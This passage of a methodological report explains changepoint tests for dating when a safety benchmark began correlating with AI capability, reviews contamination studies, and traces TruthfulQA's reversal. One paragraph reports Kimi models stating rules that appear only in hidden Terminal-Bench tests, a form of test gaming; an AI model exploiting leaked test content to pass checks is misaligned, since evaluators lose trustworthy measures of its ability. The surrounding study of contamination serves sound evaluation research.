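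The slope can change without the correlation changing, so analysts should report the residual spread before and after τ along with the two slopes.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four cohorts have three models each, with capability scores of −1, 0 and 1. The safety scores are deviations from the cohort's mean, which takes care of the intercepts:

| Cohort | Safety at capability −1 | Safety at capability 0 | Safety at capability 1 | Slope in this cohort |
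|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Three | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Four | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

If one slope applies throughout, its best value is 1.25, and the residual sum of squares is 27.5. Allowing a break gives:

| Break after cohort | Slope before | Slope after | Residual sum of squares | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1.67 | 23.3 | 1.1 |
| Two | 0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
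| Three | 0.83 | 2.5 | 23.3 | 1.1 |

The best break comes after cohort two. The F statistic compares the improvement in fit with the residual variance that remains:

F = (27.5 − 15.0) / (15.0 / 6) = 5.0

The numerator has one degree of freedom, for the extra slope. The denominator has six, because the analyst uses 12 scores to estimate four intercepts and two slopes.

If the analyst had chosen this date in advance, F would have to reach 5.99 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is only 5.0. But the analyst picked the best of three dates, which makes a large F more likely by chance. If there is no break and the residuals follow a bell curve, the largest of the three F values will be 5.0 or more about 18 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent threshold for the largest value is about 10.7.

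The data are therefore weak evidence of a break. The procedure still produces a date because one of the candidate dates always fits best, even when the data are random numbers.

In this example, the residual spread also falls from 2 before the break to 1 after it, and the correlation within cohorts rises from 0 to 0.94. If the residual spread had stayed at 2, the correlation would have risen to only 0.82 with the same new slope.

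### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, treats methods for testing whether a break happened and methods for estimating when it happened as separate innovations. The usual test computes an F statistic for a break at each admissible date and takes the largest. According to Casini and Perron, the idea goes back to Quandt in 1960, but Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, developed the general theory. Ordinary F tables don't apply because, under the hypothesis of no change, there is no true break date τ to estimate.

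The correction is large. For one changing parameter in a large sample, the 1 per cent threshold rises from 6.63 when the date is known in advance to 12.16, according to Hansen, when it isn't.

Even the corrected thresholds can be too lenient in small samples. Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting equation for US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under large-sample theory. He then simulated outcomes with no break, keeping the explanatory variables fixed, and recomputed the largest statistic for each simulation. This gave a p-value of 0.106. Most series of safety scores will probably be no longer than his, which covered about 200 quarters.

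Hansen's simulation also deals with changes in the explanatory variables, such as a wider spread of capability, which can distort the standard test. Casini and Perron warn that a change in the spread of the residuals can also severely distort tests for a change in the coefficients. Both spreads may well change in a series of AI models.

### Shuffling within developers

As with rolling correlations, the analyst can shuffle the release dates to avoid relying on large-sample theory. They find the best break in each shuffled version and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the best break in the original data.

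The analyst should subtract the cohort averages and then shuffle dates only among models from the same developer, so that every shuffled series has the same mix of developers at each date as the real one. A newcomer whose models are both capable and safe can steepen the slope across all models, as developer Q did in the earlier example. Shuffling all models freely would scatter the newcomer's models over every year and make the real series look exceptional by comparison.

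Suppose that, in the worked example, one developer made the weakest model in every cohort, another the middle one and a third the strongest. Each developer's four safety scores can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are 24³ = 13,824 arrangements in all. In exactly one sixth of them, the best break reduces the residual sum of squares by at least 12.5, the reduction in the real order, so the p-value is 0.17.

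This test gets no evidence of a change from developers with only one model, because they have nothing to swap. If a correlation appeared only because new developers entered the market, it would not count as a break. That is appropriate for asking whether existing developers changed their training, but not for asking whether the benchmark still separates safety from capability across the whole market.

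### How far the date could be off

A standard confidence interval for the date comes from work by Jushan Bai in 1997. In the version that Hansen gives for residuals of constant variance, the 95 per cent interval extends on each side of the estimate by this number of observations:

11.0 × residual spread² / (change in slope² × capability spread²)

where the capability spread is measured within cohorts. The result is a number of models, which the release rate converts into months. If the slope starts at zero, the capability spread is 1 and developers release 40 models a year, the formula gives:

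| Correlation after the change | Models on each side | Months on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 58 | 17 |

If the correlation rises only to 0.40, the interval spans nearly three years. As Casini and Perron explain, only the models released near the break carry much information about its date. Testing more of the models from those months therefore narrows the interval, while adding older models hardly does. In the worked example, the interval extends 6.6 models each way from a break after the sixth of 12 models, so it covers the whole record.

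These intervals are also too narrow when the break is small. In 2007, Elliott and Müller proposed testing each possible break date and keeping those the test doesn't reject. The resulting confidence set can have gaps. Of the methods Casini and Perron compare, this one comes closest to its stated coverage, but the set can be very wide and sometimes includes the entire sample.

Hansen applied both methods to US growth, at the 90 per cent level:

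| What changed | Best date | Bai's interval | Elliott and Müller's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting equation | Late 1980 | Spring 1979 to spring 1982 | Spring 1981 to spring 2011 |
| Variance of growth | Summer 1983 | Spring to late 1983 | Late 1980 to late 1993 |

The evidence for a break in the variance was strong, and a plot of the residual sum of squares had a sharp minimum. But one method gave an interval of about half a year, while the other gave a set of 13 years. For the forecasting equation, where the evidence was weak, the second method's set doesn't contain the best date. Hansen recommends using both methods.

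### Probabilities for each date

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every candidate date, and can include the possibility that there was no break. The analyst assigns each possibility a prior probability and multiplies it by how well that possibility predicts the data, averaged over plausible values of the slopes and other parameters. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior probabilities.

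For the worked example, let "no break" have a prior probability of one half, with the three dates sharing the other half equally. The analyst also has to say how large a change in slope to expect. The table shows the results for a typical change of one or five residual standard deviations per unit of capability, with flat priors for everything else:

| Typical change expected | No break | After cohort one | After cohort two | After cohort three |
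|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 residual standard deviation | 44% | 13% | 30% | 13% |
| 5 residual standard deviations | 64% | 6% | 24% | 6% |

The posterior shows how uncertain the date is, unlike a single best estimate. But the probability that a break happened at all depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who expects huge changes will count a moderate one as evidence against a break. Analysts should therefore choose their priors before seeing the scores and report the results under more than one prior.

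The calculation also depends on the residuals meeting the model's assumptions. *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks* (Li, 2004) used a related method to choose the number and dates of breaks in China's output and productivity, and found that the method's selection criterion was valid only for comparing models with well-behaved residuals.

### Tests for a change in the correlation itself

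Since the slope and the correlation can change separately, an analyst may want to test the correlation directly. Galeano and Wied (2012), in *Multiple break detection in the correlation structure of random variables*, do this with a cumulative comparison. Adapted to AI models, it works as follows:

1. Sort the T models by release date.
2. Compute the correlation among the first j models, for every j from 2 to T.
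3. Subtract the correlation across all T models and multiply the absolute difference by j/√T.
4. Take the largest result, rescale it for sampling variability, and compare it with 1.358, the 5 per cent threshold.

The estimated changepoint is the j at which the maximum occurs. If the test is significant, the analyst splits the series there and repeats the test on each part.

The test needs a lot of data. Galeano and Wied simulated series of 200 independent pairs of values in which the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.50 halfway through. The procedure found one change in 43 per cent of the runs and none in 57 per cent. When the rise came three quarters of the way through, it found one change in only 19 per cent. This is a serious weakness because an onset that interests developers today will often be near the end of the record.

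The estimated dates were also biased toward the middle of the series. With 200 pairs, the median estimate was 0.335 of the way through when the true change came at 0.25, and 0.625 when it came at 0.75. In a three-year record, the first estimate would be three months too late and the second four and a half months too early.

The date can remain uncertain even with more data. Galeano and Wied also examined 3,524 daily returns of IBM shares and the S&P 500 stock index. Their first search found changes in August 1999 and November 2000. When they repeated the search over the period after August 1999, the estimated date of the later change moved to November 2007. The correlations in the three final periods were 0.63, 0.58 and 0.78.

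The method assumes that averages and variances stay constant, which is unrealistic for AI models. Subtracting cohort averages handles the changing averages. For changing variances, *Change point analysis of second order characteristics in non-stationary time series* (2015) estimates the date of a change in correlation while letting the variance jump at a different date. *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series* (2018) tests whether a change exceeds a size fixed in advance, which would help analysts ignore trivial changes. Both papers deal with the correlation between a series and its own later values, so an analyst would need to adapt their methods to pairs of capability and safety scores.

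### Temporary and gradual changes

A benchmark may correlate with capability for a few years and then saturate, and a test that allows only one break can miss this pattern. Cabrieto, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series*, demonstrate this with a simulated series of 250 time points. Two variables are uncorrelated for 100 points, correlate at 0.7 for the next 50, and are uncorrelated for the last 100. Three single-break tests put the change at about the right place, but the change was not significant in any of them. These tests combine the correlated stretch with the long uncorrelated one that follows it, and in one of them the correlation for the whole period after the break was only 0.31.

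Cabrieto and colleagues' alternative splits a rolling correlation into two or more phases and compares the improvement in fit with the improvement for shuffled data. It detected the change in this series. In their wider simulations, it generally did better than the single-break tests when a correlation appeared and then vanished, but a cumulative test like Galeano and Wied's was among the best when there were only two variables and one lasting change. The analyst should choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

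The estimated date can depend heavily on the choice of method. Cabrieto and colleagues applied four methods to the daily mood ratings of one patient, who relapsed into depression on day 127 of an experiment. All four detected a change in the correlations, but one placed it at day 76, two at day 89 and one at day 116.

Gradual changes cause a different problem, because the two-slope model assumes a sudden step. Suppose the slope is zero throughout 2023, climbs steadily during 2024 and 2025, and stays constant in 2026. If AI models come out at an even rate, the best-fitting single step is at the start of January 2025, a year after the climb began. An event in mid-2024 would seem to have come before the change, even though the slope had already been rising for six months.

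The analyst can fit a ramp with separate start and end dates and compare it with the step, but telling the two apart takes even more data than detecting a change. In this example, with 40 models a year and a correlation that ends at 0.71, a single step reduces the residual sum of squares by about 22 times the residual variance, compared with a constant slope. Replacing the step with the true ramp reduces it by only about 4 times the residual variance more. An ordinary significance test would detect a difference of that size about half the time, and less often once corrected for the search over dates. If both shapes fit, the analyst should report the range of onset dates under both.

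### How quickly analysts could detect a change

The closest published simulations concern the growth of capability itself. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration in AI progress. They generated artificial models whose capability rose linearly until a set date and then rose faster, and gave each model scores on only some of the artificial benchmarks. They estimated capability from those scores, fitted two straight lines with an unknown breakpoint to the leading models, and counted a detection when the second line was steeper than the first by a preset factor.

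In the main example, detecting a doubling of the growth rate took about three months from when it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection speed. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

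In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At that average rate, if one series in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected all of those, only about 40 per cent of its reports would be correct. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

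On real data, the best breakpoint was in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7 and moved the date to mid-2024.

Ho and colleagues did not simulate a change in correlation, which should be harder to detect than a change in growth rate. When growth speeds up, each new model lies further above the old trend than the last. At their growth rate of 0.55 units a year and an example noise level of 0.05, doubling the rate puts models almost three noise standard deviations above the old trend after three months, and 11 after a year. A change in the slope between capability and safety doesn't accumulate this way. The expected safety score of a model with average capability stays the same, and that of a model one standard deviation above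 average shifts by the same amount in the twelfth month as in the first.

One way to compare the two is to add up the squared shifts of all the new models, in units of noise variance. With 40 models a year, and a correlation that jumps from 0 to 0.71:

| Time since the change | Doubled trend | New correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | 10 |
| 12 months | about 1,600 | 40 |

These figures don't account for the need to estimate the old trend and the old slope, so they are optimistic in both columns. A rise to a correlation of 0.71 is also very large. If the correlation rises only to 0.40, the total after a year is about 8, and the analyst still has to correct for the search over dates.

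## Matching an estimated date to an event

Once analysts have a range of dates for the onset, they will want to know what caused it. The likeliest causes are the benchmark's publication, its first use in model cards, and a new method of post-training (the training that follows the initial pretraining). These events reach different models after different delays, so each should leave its own pattern:

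| Event | Models exposed | Delay before exposed models appear | Pattern if it caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the benchmark | Any model still in training | About 3 to 8 months for recent models, if the items enter pretraining data | Many developers change at about the same time, mainly on the public items |
| First use in model cards | Models from developers that use the benchmark | None, since the card comes out with the model | Developers change one by one |
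| New post-training method | Models trained with it | Often shorter, because post-training comes last | Several safety benchmarks change together, including unpublished ones, while base models stay the same |

The delay after publication used to vary more. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) lists training data cutoffs and release dates for models released between 2020 and 2023. The gap between the two was about 3 months for BLOOM, 18 for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34 for Fairseq MoE. For a series that includes models from these years, analysts should use each model's cutoff where they can find one.

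Exposure can also begin before publication. Li and Flanigan found that later GPT-3 models did well on the FOMC dataset, even though the dataset was released after those models' training data ended. The dataset's creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those queries. The same could happen with a safety benchmark if its creators test commercial models before publishing it.

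A model card shows when a developer first reported a benchmark, but the developer may already have been training for it. If so, the onset of the correlation could come one or two releases before the first card that reports the benchmark, even though the developer's adoption of it caused the correlation. The first card may also mark the start of selective reporting, which is another source of false onsets. Post-training methods are even harder to date because developers often don't disclose when they began using them.

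### Developers that adopt at different times

A single dividing date, such as the November 2023 cutoff in some training experiments, applies to every developer, so any other industry-wide change around then could also explain the result. Adoption dates that differ between developers are more informative, because each developer's slope should rise after its own adoption. Developers that haven't yet adopted the benchmark show what would have happened without it.

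In this invented example, the entries are slopes, in points of safety score per unit of capability:

| Developer | Adopts the benchmark | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Second half of 2024 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | First half of 2025 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R | Second half of 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| S | Not yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
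| Average | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average climbs steadily, so it can't be matched to a particular event, but each developer's slope rises exactly when that developer adopts the benchmark. There are 24 ways to assign the four entries in the adoption column to the four developers, and only one matches the slopes perfectly. If adoption were unrelated to the slopes, the probability of a perfect match would be 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. This test would be impossible if all four developers had adopted the benchmark on the same date, because swapping the dates would change nothing.

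Real slopes would be much noisier because most developers release only a few models per half-year. Analysts would therefore pool the data from all developers to estimate one average effect of adoption, while still using a separate adoption date for each developer.

Some evidence suggests that developers follow different paths. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital robot test, violation rates fell consistently with release date among Claude and GPT models, but the trend was weaker or changed direction among Gemini and Qwen models. Fitting a single changepoint to all 72 models would hide these differences. These are trends in safety scores over time, however, and don't show whether the scores' correlation with capability changed.

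A developer might also start reporting a benchmark because its models have just begun to do well on it, in which case the improvement led to the adoption. Analysts can check for a rise in the slope before the adoption date, though training for the benchmark that began before the first card would produce the same rise.

### Why it is easy to find a matching event

If the interval for the onset spans 12 months and a plausible event occurs every two months, about six events fit. If an event can take three to eight months to affect released models, the candidates come from a 17-month period, which contains eight or nine events. An analyst who looks for a cause after seeing the scores will almost certainly find a plausible one, as the several possible dates for TruthfulQA illustrate.

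*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, provides a real example of such a match. It plots models' resistance to being induced to manipulate people against their release dates. Three models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored between 30 and 33 per cent, while most from mid to late 2025 scored between 1 and 5 per cent. The paper links the drop to the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This explanation is plausible because the paper had already found lower resistance among those models. But many other things changed in 2025, and the dates alone can't show which change caused the drop.

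Comparing reasoning models with other models released at the same time would be a better test. DeepSeek-R1, one of the low scorers, first came out in January 2025, the same month as Mistral Small, one of the three high scorers. If the paper tested that first version of R1, the contrast supports an explanation based on model type, but it may have tested the updated version that DeepSeek released in May.

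Instead of searching for an event, an analyst can fix the date in advance from documents such as release logs, model cards and papers. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the records this requires. Its benchmark tests how well AI agents develop games in Roblox Studio. The first 47 core tasks came out on 14 October 2025, 30 debugging tasks on 3 March 2026, and 40 more core tasks on 14 April 2026. Because the benchmark has three publication dates, an analyst has to specify which one to test as well as the expected delay.

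Fixing the date in advance also makes the statistical test more powerful. In the worked example of a changepoint analysis, the p-value was 0.18 after correcting for the search over dates. It would have been 0.07 if documents had pointed to the same break date before anyone saw the scores.

Even with documented dates, choosing one after seeing the plot raises the chance of a false positive. Testing six documented dates at the 5 per cent level gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

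### Comparing the public benchmark with a withheld one

A stronger design uses two sets of items that test the same behavior, one public and one withheld. The same models take both, and the analyst computes

(change in correlation on the public set) − (change in correlation on the withheld set)

For example, with invented correlations:

| Set | Models released before publication | Models released after publication | Change |
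|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Withheld | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Difference | | | 0.33 |

The correlation rose by 0.17 even on items that developers couldn't have seen. A wider spread of capability or generally better safety training could explain that part. The remaining 0.33 appears only on the public items, as one would expect if publication had caused it. A new post-training method that improved behavior in general would raise the correlation on both sets of items by about the same amount.

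Using the same models for both sets makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusual model affects both correlations. If each period has 30 independent models, and scores on the two sets correlate at 0.9 before publication and 0.8 after it, the difference has a standard error of about 0.14 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.60. With different models for each set, the standard error would be about 0.34 and the interval would include zero.

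Ideally, the benchmark's creators would split the items at random before publishing any of them. If they didn't, researchers can write a matching set later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running both sets several times with the same model, prompt, tools, number of retries and scoring. It notes that later-written items work only for models whose training data ends before those items are published. It also reports that, across 20 models, some scores were up to 16 points higher on public items than on the matched items.

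A gap like that doesn't prove contamination (test content entering the training data), because the new items may be harder. If the extra difficulty lowers every model's score equally, it doesn't change the correlations. A large gap also isn't inevitable. In *GIM* (2026), ability estimates from public and private items correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, with no sign that any model did better only on the public items.

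Developers may also learn from the withheld set, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the items. And if the withheld items merely reword the public ones, training on the public set may also raise scores on the withheld set. *LeakScale* (2026) deliberately exposed models to tasks and found that their scores also improved on reworded and restructured versions. In either case, the difference in correlations understates the effect of publication.

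The comparison also needs models from both sides of the publication date. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to detect contamination by comparing models with training cutoffs before and after each benchmark's release. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, all 12 models had cutoffs at or after the release, so there were no earlier models to compare them with. A stable effect appeared only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. For a safety benchmark, researchers may need to retest older models to get a large enough comparison group.

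### Placebo dates and placebo benchmarks

Analysts can check their method by repeating the whole calculation at several placebo dates, when no relevant event took place, and comparing the results with the one for the real date. If the method often finds equally large changes at placebo dates, the result for the real event is unremarkable.

The placebo comparisons should use only models released before the event could have had any effect. Otherwise, some comparisons will include the real change. There should also be many placebo dates. With 19, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, which occurs when the real result is larger than all the placebo results. Few series of safety scores are long enough for 19 separate comparisons.

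A placebo benchmark is one that the event couldn't have affected but that other changes in the models could. For example, to test the effect of publishing a benchmark in 2024, an analyst could use a similar benchmark that only its creators saw before 2026. If the unpublished benchmark's correlation with capability also rose in 2024, publication is unlikely to be the main cause.

*CleanScore* (2026) used this approach to check a method for detecting contamination. The paper describes training a model on the exact wording of some questions from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, then applying the method to ARC, a science benchmark left out of that training. The contamination measure moved by only 0.023 on ARC, which was not significant, even though the training had lowered the model's performance by nine points for reasons unrelated to contamination. The method therefore did not register this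 general drop in performance as contamination.

Placebo results will rarely be exactly zero. Dave and colleagues included a null case in their simulation of AI evaluation, in which the private test had the same weight as the public one. On every benchmark, the gap they were tracking still widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, about what chance would produce. The relevant comparison is therefore between the size of the placebo changes and the size of the real one.

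### What related studies have found

No published study seems to have used these comparisons to explain why a safety benchmark's correlation with capability changed. Some studies have used similar designs to look for contamination, but they measured test scores or signs of memorisation, so they can't show when a correlation began.

Li and Flanigan made an early comparison of this kind with 12 models and 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training data ended, and in the other 56 it came out after. Models beat a simple baseline (always giving the most common answer) significantly more often on the earlier datasets. The later datasets didn't appear to be harder, since the accuracy of a model trained separately for each task was unrelated to the year of release. But the pairs reuse the same few models and datasets, so they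 are far from independent.

Li and Flanigan also report a finding that is closer to a public-against-withheld comparison. From the GPT-3 version davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets released before 2021 and fell on those released later. A general improvement should have raised both. They say that comparing dates will catch most contamination but also raise false alarms, since other causes can produce the same pattern. The method can also miss contamination. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites research on code by Cao and colleagues in which scores did not always fall on material from after the cutoff.

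*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) looks for memorisation instead of comparing accuracy. It measures how confidently a model predicts the text of a test item before and after the model is shown another item from the same benchmark. The extra item usually raises confidence if the benchmark is new to the model, but can lower it by disrupting memorised patterns if it isn't. The contamination score is the percentage of items on which confidence drops.

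They applied this to six models and an annual mathematics competition. The median contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for competition years after a model's training cutoff than for earlier years. (The paper's table labels the competition as the International Mathematical Olympiad but cites datasets from another contest, the AIME.) This fits memorisation of older problems, but a change in the style of the problems could also have caused the drop, because the models have similar cutoffs. The years 2024 and 2025 count as "after" for all six models, while 2023 counts as "after" for two Llama models and "before" for the other four. Comparing the 2023 scores across models would be more informative, but the paper reports only the grouped results.

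Turkel and colleagues looked for a change across model generations. They kept the reference solutions private for 46 core tasks from October 2025 and published them for 38 from April 2026. For each model, they subtracted the April pass rate from the October one, then measured how this gap changed between older and newer models in the same family. The change ranged from −5.8 points for Gemini to +2.9 for GPT. The mean across four families was −1.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6.9 to 5.0, so the gap showed no clear change.

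This is weak evidence against contamination. The prompts and automated checks were public for both groups of tasks, so neither was fully withheld. The researchers ran the models between May and July 2026, less than four months after the April release, so few models could have had the April solutions in their training data. Turkel and colleagues add that their test can't detect contamination shared by older and newer models.

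Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found much more direct evidence of leaked test content. They gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked if the model reproduced another complete test question with any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt. They then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

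| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Chance can't plausibly explain most of these matches. The ERNIE model reproduced a typing error from HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The exception is WinoGrande, where all four models matched between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of items. Its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one can often produce the other. Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, though they still count the matched items as wrong in the adjusted average.

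The adjusted scores don't show how the models would have performed without the leak, because a model gets no credit for a leaked item even if it could have solved it unaided. They also depend on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but may have different reference solutions. The ERNIE model reproduced 98.8 per cent of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and its solution for only 6.1 per cent. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, its average would fall to 60.9.

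The results for base models can't show that leakage is accelerating, despite the paper's title, because they cover four models from different developers and no earlier versions. The paper's evidence of change over time comes from two successive models by one developer. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on 1. Each model had one attempt per task, and an automated judge decided whether the attempt stated such a rule. The difference is probably not due to chance (p is about 0.02 if the tasks are independent). Qin and colleagues were replicating a report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which was not peer reviewed and found such rules in 23.3 per cent of the newer model's attempts and none of the older one's.

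## TruthfulQA: a reversal with several possible dates

TruthfulQA is a safety benchmark whose relation to capability seems to have reversed. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They expected larger models to do worse because larger models are better at imitating the text they learn from, including its misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

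The benchmark has two forms. In the generation form, the model writes an answer and human judges decide whether it is true. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the judges also rate whether the answer is informative. In the multiple-choice form, the score depends on the probability the model assigns to each of several prepared answers. Each question in the MC1 version has 2 to 13 answers, only one of them correct, and random guessing would score 22.6 per cent.

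### What the 2021 paper found

Lin and colleagues tested four model families. These are the generation results for the smallest and largest model in each, with sizes in parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million, 175 billion | 37.0%, 20.4% | 14.2%, 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million, 6 billion | 43.6%, 26.8% | 10.3%, 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million, 1.5 billion | 35.4%, 29.3% | 12.4%, 20.8% |
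| UnifiedQA | 60 million, 2.8 billion | 58.0%, 54.0% | 8.0%, 19.1% |

The largest model in every family was less truthful than the smallest. But it gave more answers that were both truthful and informative, because many of the small models' truthful answers contained no information. The sign of the correlation with size therefore depended on the metric from the start. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation was −0.65 for truthful answers and 0.75 for answers that were both truthful and informative.

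Smaller models also scored higher on the multiple-choice form. The largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 12 per cent lower than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than chance.

The way the questions were chosen explains part of the decline. For 437 of them, Lin and colleagues discarded any draft question that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which was bound to lower that model's score. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. On those, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest instead of falling further.

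Lin and colleagues also made an ordinary version of each question by changing a few words, for example replacing "broomsticks" with "mops" in a question about what they can be used for. Larger models did better on these, so the decline was specific to questions about misconceptions.

### The 2024 result

Ren and colleagues (2024) found that MC1 scores correlated with capability at 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models, and with training computation at 0.83 among chat models. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the first figure is 0.62 to 0.91, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

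They also ran the generation form, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their results can be set beside the 2021 correlations with size:

| Metric | 2021, 14 models | 2024, base models | 2024, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | −0.65 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Truthful and informative | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The comparison is rough, because the 2021 column uses model size instead of a capability score and human judges instead of GPT-4o. Still, only the first row changes sign, so an analyst who had always tracked answers that were both truthful and informative would have seen no reversal.

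Among the 2024 base models, more capable models tended to be less informative (a correlation of −0.49), whereas in 2021 larger models were more informative. Some of the gain in truthfulness among base models may therefore come from answers that give little information.

A generic prompt can't explain the MC1 reversal if both studies used one. Ren and colleagues' software began each test with a few general questions and answers, none of them misleading. The default prompt in the 2021 paper was of the same kind, with six exchanges on topics such as telescopes and the 1992 Olympics.

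However, the prompt strongly affects scores on this benchmark. The largest GPT-3 model gave truthful answers 20.4 per cent of the time with the default prompt, 58.1 per cent with one that asked for careful research, and 12.5 per cent with one full of conspiracy theories. This 45.6-point range is much wider than the 17-point gap between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

Model size is a bigger difference between the two studies. The median model had 1.3 billion parameters in 2021 and about 13.5 billion in the 2024 chat panel. Thirteen of the 14 earlier models had 6.7 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 5 of the 26 later ones. If scores fall with size among small models and rise among large ones, the two studies would get opposite signs even if nothing had changed over time.

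### A chronology

Developers began using the benchmark within months. *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's December 2021 report on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, used MC1 in a different format. The prompt described a highly knowledgeable AI and displayed all the answer choices, whereas Lin and colleagues had scored each answer separately. Anthropic and OpenAI also evaluated models on TruthfulQA around that time.

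In a later revision of their paper, Lin and colleagues collected these results and reported that scores rose with model size again among the largest Anthropic, Gopher and InstructGPT models (InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human preferences). The rise was so slow that, by simple extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48 per cent. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice, and they warned that each trend was based on three models.

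TruthfulQA then became part of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the leaderboard's 2024 overhaul, the first version launched in 2023 and combined six benchmarks.

During that period, developers of open models began using preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from May 2023. In *Brainstorming*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, a user complained that models made by merging and DPO had taken all the top ranks and proposed excluding any model tuned on TruthfulQA data.

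Several sources document overlap between tuning data and the test. Another forum post, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, reports that both preference datasets contained TruthfulQA prompts and that many high-scoring models with 7 billion parameters were affected. YodelJudo, in *TruthfulQA contamination*, credits Allen AI with showing the contamination in ultrafeedback-binarized and lists two cleaned versions. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that some instruction tuning sets included TruthfulQA. They replaced all the leaderboard's tests.

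| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Publication of TruthfulQA |
| December 2021 | Reports on Gopher and on models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| March 2022 | OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT |
| 2023 | Launch of the Open LLM Leaderboard |
| May 2023 | Publication of DPO |
| June 2024 | Removal of TruthfulQA from the leaderboard |
| July 2024 | Ren and colleagues' correlations |
| January 2025 | New multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA |

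The first positive slopes appeared before the leaderboard and DPO existed, so neither can have started the reversal. Both could still have strengthened the correlation later.

### Does the sign change at a particular size?

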